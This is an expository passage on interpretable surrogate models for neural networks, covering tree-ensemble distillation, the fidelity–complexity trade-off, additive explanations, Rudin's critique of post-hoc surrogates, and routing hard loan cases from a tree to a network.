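A smaller model isn't always easier to read. Vu and Watson (2026), in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles*, compress ensembles to fit on devices with very little memory. Their method, SCATE, uses the fact that a forest's prediction is a weighted average of its training targets:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\,y_i$$

The weight $w_i(x)$ grows with how often $x$ lands in the same leaf as training row $i$. In a surrogate, the targets $y_i$ would be the network's outputs. The weights between all pairs of training rows form a table, which a standard decomposition breaks into patterns, ordered by how much of the table each explains. SCATE keeps about 50 patterns, trains a small neural network to compute them for new cases, and adds them up with fixed coefficients.

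When limited to 10 kilobytes, roughly a thousandth of the original size, SCATE had the best average rank among seven methods. Its accuracy, measured as $R^2$ against the true values rather than the forest's predictions, was 0.56 on abalone data, compared with 0.55 for the full forest. It was 0.80 compared with 0.91 on concrete data, and 0.68 compared with 0.94 on bike data.

Vu and Watson acknowledge that SCATE gives up whatever interpretability the trees had. If someone had copied a neural network into trees to understand it, SCATE would turn those trees back into a neural network.

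### Checking the smaller copy against the network

When a tree ensemble is a surrogate for a neural network, every reduction of the ensemble adds another approximation. In the comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues, SIRUS, Node Harvest and RuleFit each fitted a second forest to the first forest's predictions and extracted rules from the second. If the first forest had been a surrogate for a network, the rules would have been three approximations away from that network.

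The errors of the separate steps give only a range for the final error. If the ensemble disagrees with the network on 5% of cases, and a small tree disagrees with the ensemble on 8%, the tree can disagree with the network on 3% to 13%. Similarly, suppose the ensemble has an $R^2$ of 0.95 against the network, the tree has an $R^2$ of 0.90 against the ensemble, and the outputs of the network and the ensemble vary by the same amount. The tree's $R^2$ against the network can then be anywhere between about 0.71 and 0.99. An analyst should run the network and the final model on the same new cases and compare their outputs.

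The analyst can also use the same data to improve the small tree, by keeping its tests and replacing the value in each leaf with the network's average output on the query points that land there. This can't increase the squared error on those points, and it removes some of the error that the ensemble introduced. The analyst then needs a separate set of cases to measure the corrected tree's fidelity.

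Feature attributions need a similar check, because they add up to the surrogate's output, not the network's. In the first loan example, the average output and the surrogate tree's output for applicant H are both 0.60. The path contributions are −0.175 for a low income and +0.175 for a low debt, so the two seem to cancel out. But the network's output for H is 0.40, so the attributions leave out a difference of 0.20 that the loan officer wants explained.

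## What accuracy a readable surrogate gives up

A smaller surrogate has fewer leaves, rules or curves to fit the network's outputs, so it usually matches them less closely. How much fidelity an analyst should give up depends on how fast fidelity falls as the surrogate shrinks and on what the surrogate is for.

### Writing the choice as a formula

An analyst can make the choice explicit by looking for the surrogate $s$ that minimises

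$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(s(x_i),\,t(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,C(s)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the gap between the surrogate's output and the network's, $C(s)$ is the surrogate's complexity, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of complexity. Tree regularization adds a similar penalty, the average path length, when training the network itself.

If the loss is $1-R^2$ and $C$ counts leaves, then $\lambda$ is the smallest gain in $R^2$ that justifies another leaf. The table applies this to the small loan tree and the shorter trees left by removing its splits from the bottom up.

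| Leaves | $R^2$ | Total with $\lambda=0.10$ | Total with $\lambda=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The fourth leaf raises $R^2$ by 0.12, so it is worth keeping at a price of 0.10 but not at 0.15.

These figures overstate how much accuracy a smaller tree has to give up, because the tree-growing program picks one split at a time. A different tree, with only three leaves, tests whether income is above 32 and then, for the higher incomes, whether debt is above 22. Its $R^2$ is 0.81, almost the same as the four-leaf tree's. Finding the best tree of a given size means searching through combinations of splits, which is NP-hard in general. Vidal and Ferry report that the best solvers for one broad class of such problems are a thousand to a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because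 of better hardware, so an exact search is now practical for some small models.

It is less obvious what $C$ should count. Vidal and Ferry treat a model as simpler if it is more compact, uses fewer features and has fewer interactions, but these measures can rank models differently. A tree with ten leaves has nine tests, but a single path may combine five features. An additive model of 20 features has no interactions, but a reader has to look at 20 curves. In a rule list, the number of features per rule may matter more than the number of rules, because a person has to keep all of a rule's conditions in mind at once.

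In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) cites the common estimate that people can handle about seven items at a time, but argues that no single definition of interpretability suits every field. For example, a lender might care less about a model's size than about a guarantee that more debt never raises an applicant's score.

### How fidelity falls as a tree shrinks

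*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) measured fidelity against the number of leaves for four kinds of tree. All four put a linear model in each leaf and split where a single linear model fits badly. SLIM tries every feature and threshold. GUIDE, MOB and CTree first choose the feature with a statistical test and then look for a threshold, which prevents features with many possible thresholds from being chosen too often.

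They used artificial data with 1,000 training points and 500 test points, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The first set of data followed

$$y = x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$$

plus a little noise, with each feature between −1 and 1. The table shows how closely the trees copied an XGBoost model of these data on the test points, with the strictest and the loosest of three stopping rules.

| Method | Leaves, strict rule | $R^2$ | Leaves, loose rule | $R^2$ |
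|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 2.3 | 0.963 | 14.3 | 0.991 |
| GUIDE | 2.3 | 0.963 | 14.2 | 0.991 |
| MOB | 10.9 | 0.990 | 12.9 | 0.991 |
| CTree | 12.1 | 0.990 | 14.1 | 0.990 |

None of the teachers in the study was a neural network, but the trees used only the teachers' outputs, so they would copy a network with similar outputs equally well.

Simple arithmetic explains why two leaves are nearly enough. The product $3x_2x_3$ accounts for 15% of the variation in the function, and the rest is linear. If a tree cuts $x_3$ into $k$ equal slices and fits a linear model in each, it misses $1/k^2$ of that 15%:

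$$R^2 = 1-\frac{0.15}{k^2}$$

One linear model therefore has an $R^2$ of 0.85, a tree with two leaves has 0.963, and a tree with four has 0.991. Herbinger and colleagues also copied a linear model that contained the correct interaction, and their SLIM trees with about 16 leaves reached 0.9993, compared with 0.9994 from the formula. XGBoost is harder to copy this closely, probably because its output changes in small steps that a linear model smooths over.

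With this curve, the trade-off formula becomes $0.15/k^2+\lambda k$, which is lowest near $k=(0.3/\lambda)^{1/3}$. A penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ per leaf gives a tree with three leaves, and a penalty one tenth as large gives one with seven. The best size is therefore not very sensitive to $\lambda$, which helps because an analyst can only guess at its value.

The leaf counts again exclude the coefficients, and a 14-leaf tree has 56 of them here. But an ordinary tree, which has a constant in each leaf, would need far more leaves. To reach an $R^2$ of 0.963 with constants, a regular grid needs 64 leaves, with two intervals for $x_1$, eight for $x_2$ and four for $x_3$.

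In the second dataset, the slope of one feature depended on a yes-or-no feature and on whether a third feature was above its average, so the data fell into four groups that could each be described by a linear model. SLIM and GUIDE produced trees with four leaves in every run at the loosest setting. MOB and CTree tended to split on the feature whose slope varied rather than on the features that determined the slope, and ended up with many more leaves and lower fidelity.

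Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM or GUIDE for data that probably contain such groups. When numerical features interact smoothly, they prefer MOB and CTree, whose trees vary less between runs. On the first dataset, with the middle stopping rule, SLIM's copies of XGBoost had from 2 to 14 leaves. For smooth interactions, they also suggest trying an additive model with a few pairs of features, because a tree needs many splits to follow a smooth interaction.

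Simplifying a copy can reduce its accuracy more on real data. In the intensive-care study by Che and colleagues, for example, single-tree copies always predicted deaths less accurately than boosted-tree copies of the same networks.

### Which explanations people can use

The most accurate surrogate isn't always the most useful one. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compared four ways to describe a complex model as a sum of functions of one feature each. Training an additive student on the model's outputs was generally more accurate than using partial dependence plots, Shapley values or gradients. Trees tended to be more accurate than all four because they can represent interactions between features. But in a user study, people who worked in machine learning made better use of the additive explanations on various tasks.

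One likely reason is that an additive model shows the whole effect of debt in one curve. In a tree, debt may appear in several branches with different thresholds, and the reader has to combine them.

Two smaller studies had mixed results on how well people read trees. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes a pilot with eight people, six with a background in machine learning. They received a tree that approximated a model near one of its predictions, and short instructions for extracting different kinds of explanation from it. All eight rated the task as difficult or very difficult. Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on a tree that copied a random forest for diabetes risk, and 91% correctly answered a question about the tree.

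The difference may come from the tasks. Bastani and colleagues tested, among other tasks, following one patient down a tree, which is easy. Working out by hand how a prediction would change under different conditions takes more effort, and a program could do it instead.

A different risk with additive explanations is that a person can read them correctly and still mispredict the network. In the earlier example about medical costs, obesity affects the network's predictions only for smokers. The additive copy misses this, so someone relying on its obesity curve could be wrong about every patient. Anyone testing an explanation should therefore ask people to predict the network's outputs and score their answers against the network, not the surrogate.

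### Borrowing interactions from a foundation model

Adding a few interactions to an additive model can correct errors like this one, but the analyst has to choose which to add. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a tabular foundation model to choose them. Their method, TabDistill, has four steps:

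1. Give the training table to TabPFN-2.
2. For each row, hide different subsets of the features and record how the prediction changes, with a budget of 500 queries. From these, find the small groups of features whose combined effect differs most from the sum of their separate effects.
3. Count how often each group turns up over all the rows, and keep the most frequent ones.
4. Train an explainable boosting machine, a boosted additive model, with those groups as its only interactions.

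The last step trains the additive model on the true labels rather than on TabPFN-2's predictions, so the result isn't a surrogate for TabPFN-2. TabPFN-2 does affect which groups of features the model may combine. These groups can contain up to three features, whereas the standard method for explainable boosting machines finds only pairs.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions on each dataset and averaged each one's ranks; a lower average is better.

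| Interactions allowed | Average error: TabDistill | Average error: standard | AUC: TabDistill | AUC: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 4.00 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 3.59 | 3.77 |

TabDistill's advantage in average error was largest with a single interaction. Its advantage in AUC was largest with three interactions, and the standard method had the better AUC with five or six.

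Ranks don't show how much accuracy the better interactions added. Seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill, so losing to all of them by a tiny margin would put the standard method in eighth place. Allowing each method the same number of interactions also doesn't make the models equally complex, because a group of three features is harder to read than a pair. In a test on prices of used Fiat 500 cars, for example, TabDistill chose longitude, latitude and model type as one group. An analyst can draw a pair as a single heat map, but this group needs a separate map for each model type.

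On one collection of regression datasets, Jia and colleagues also compared the additive model, using four of these interactions, to other kinds of model. Its average rank on absolute error was 2.26, behind TabPFN at 1.63 but ahead of XGBoost at 3.30. Linear regression (4.33) and a single decision tree (4.78) did much worse. This is encouraging for readable models, but the comparison didn't include an additive model with ordinary pairs, so the borrowed interactions may have contributed little to the result.

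### Rudin's objection to surrogates

Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should use a surrogate to justify a black-box model in decisions with serious consequences, such as bail or medical treatment. Some of the surrogate's explanations will be false unless it always matches the model, in which case it could replace the model.

If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, Rudin argues, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a user who doesn't know which one can't trust the explanations or the model. Even a surrogate that almost always agrees with the model may still use different features. Rudin's example is ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, in a nonlinear way that the linear model couldn't copy. Rudin proposes calling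 such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Another, practical objection is that someone who suspects a mistake has two models to check. The surrogate also doesn't correct errors in the original model's inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants have at least one error in their record. Rudin describes a three-rule model that is as accurate as COMPAS but uses only age and the number of past crimes. At the same error rate, about 2% of records would have an error in those two inputs.

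The first half of the argument is strongest when the user sees only the surrogate. But a bank can run both the surrogate and the network on every applicant and withhold the explanation when they disagree. This removes explanations that give a different decision from the network's, but not those that give the same decision for a different reason.

The second half assumes that a faithful surrogate is also readable. An ensemble of 300 trees may copy a network almost perfectly and could replace it, but the bank would understand the ensemble's decisions little better than the network's. Rudin is right that the bank should use a copy if it is faithful, readable and as accurate as the network.

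How often this happens depends on how much accuracy readable models give up. Rudin rejects the idea of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

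Vidal and Ferry give a reason to expect this, which is that many tasks have a large number of different models with almost equal accuracy. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect. It often lets an analyst choose a model that is easy to read, but these models aren't guaranteed to include a simple one.

### Networks and trees on tables in 2026

When Rudin wrote, boosted trees were usually the most accurate models for tabular data, and benchmark studies in 2022 still found them more accurate than neural networks. Tabular foundation models have since changed this.

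Prior Labs published results for TabPFN-3 in May 2026. On TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3 beat tuned ensembles of XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM models in about 80% of comparisons. A slower version with extra computation for each table won about 93%. TabPFN-3 also ranked first over 274 datasets from TALENT, another public benchmark. On 13 datasets with between 100,000 and a million rows, it outperformed boosted trees tuned for eight hours.

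Prior Labs sells the model and ran these tests itself, and it chose the 13 large datasets. A win rate also doesn't show the size of the lead. But Tanna and colleagues, who work for a different company, also found the best foundation model clearly ahead of XGBoost on their 153 datasets. Networks still have limits on very large tables. Prior Labs has validated TabPFN-3 on tables with up to a million rows only when they have at most 200 features, and it acknowledges that the model's compression of each row can become a bottleneck when a table has very many rows and features.

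These results weaken the assumption that a readable model will be as accurate as the best alternative. They don't refute Rudin's claim, because they compare networks with boosted ensembles, which aren't readable either. On the medical datasets of Tanna and colleagues, logistic regression came within 0.02 of the best foundation model in average AUC. A hospital might accept that loss for a model that its doctors can check. Since the loss varies between tables, measuring it requires training both kinds of model and comparing them on held-out true labels.

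### Reasons to use a surrogate anyway

Often the person who needs an explanation can't replace the network, because a company or public agency has already chosen it. A defendant's lawyer, for example, can't decide which risk score the court uses. Rudin accepts that companies profit from keeping their models secret and sees no remedy except a change in policy. Until policy changes, outsiders need some way to examine these models, but the surrogate they build may be a poor copy, as in the COMPAS audit. The agency that buys the score doesn't have the same excuse, because it could have chosen the three-rule model.

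A readable model may also learn better from a network's labels than from those in the data, which would make the network worth training even if the readable model then replaces it. The evidence is mixed. Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees were more accurate than trees trained on the true labels in all four of their tasks, but Kim and colleagues' forests gained from the network's labels on only three of five datasets. Rudin would probably not object to using a network this way, since she accepts that black-box models can be useful during development. The readable model makes its own decisions, and its users don't need to know whether it resembles the network.

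Finally, an auditor may only want to find faults. A surrogate that is wrong about a tenth of applicants could still reveal that a network penalises people for something irrelevant. The audit of the Chicago police score, for example, correctly identified which features the score used. But Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules for bail decisions show that a surrogate can also hide a fault. An auditor should treat a suspicious pattern in the surrogate as a lead and test it by changing that feature in the network's inputs. If the surrogate shows nothing suspicious, the auditor has learned much less. An auditor who has only a list of past scores, as in the COMPAS audit, can't run the test.

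### Sending only the hard cases to the network

A bank can use a small tree to decide the ordinary cases and send the difficult ones to the neural network. For the ordinary cases, the tree's explanation is exactly right, because the tree produced the decision.

In this invented example, the bank has measured how often each model is wrong about repayment in each leaf of a four-leaf tree.

| Leaf | Share of applicants | Tree's error | Network's error |
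|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 40% | 3% | 3% |
| High income, high debt | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| Low income, low debt | 15% | 30% | 18% |
| Low income, high debt | 25% | 8% | 7% |

The tree alone misclassifies 10.1% of applicants, and the network alone misclassifies 7.65%. If the bank sends only the applicants with low income and low debt to the network, the overall error is 8.3%. The bank gets almost three quarters of the network's accuracy advantage over the tree, and 85% of applicants still get a decision that a loan officer can follow.

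To choose the leaves, the bank can set a price $\mu$ for each decision that nobody can read. The total cost is then

$$\sum_{j} p_j\,\min\{e_j,\; n_j+\mu\}$$

where $p_j$ is the share of applicants in leaf $j$, $e_j$ is the tree's error there, and $n_j$ is the network's. A leaf goes to the network if this lowers its error by more than $\mu$. With $\mu$ at 5 percentage points, only the third leaf qualifies, and at 1.5 points the second does too. The bank should estimate the errors on cases that it didn't use to train either model, because a tree's error on its own training cases is too low.

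The rule for sending cases to the network also has to be readable. Here the rule is one of the tree's leaves. If the bank instead used a second network to pick out the difficult cases, nobody could explain why one applicant got a readable decision and another didn't.

The main drawback is that the applicants with the least clear cases get no explanation, and they may be the most likely to ask for one. They may also come disproportionately from one group. The bank could send them to a loan officer. It could also give them a surrogate's explanation of the network's decision, but then Rudin's objection would apply again, though only to 15% of applicants.

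This arrangement requires a tree that can handle the ordinary cases, and a tree is unlikely to do that with raw images or text. *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses putting trees inside the network for such data. One existing method rearranges a trained network's last layer into a decision tree and interprets each branch from the examples that reach it, but the earlier layers remain just as hard to read. The post also proposes building the whole network as a tree of small networks, so that an analyst could inspect, replace or remove one branch at a time. It gives no accuracy figures for such a network. Splitting a hypothetical network of 300 trillion parameters into pieces of 500,000 parameters each would leave 600 million pieces to inspect.
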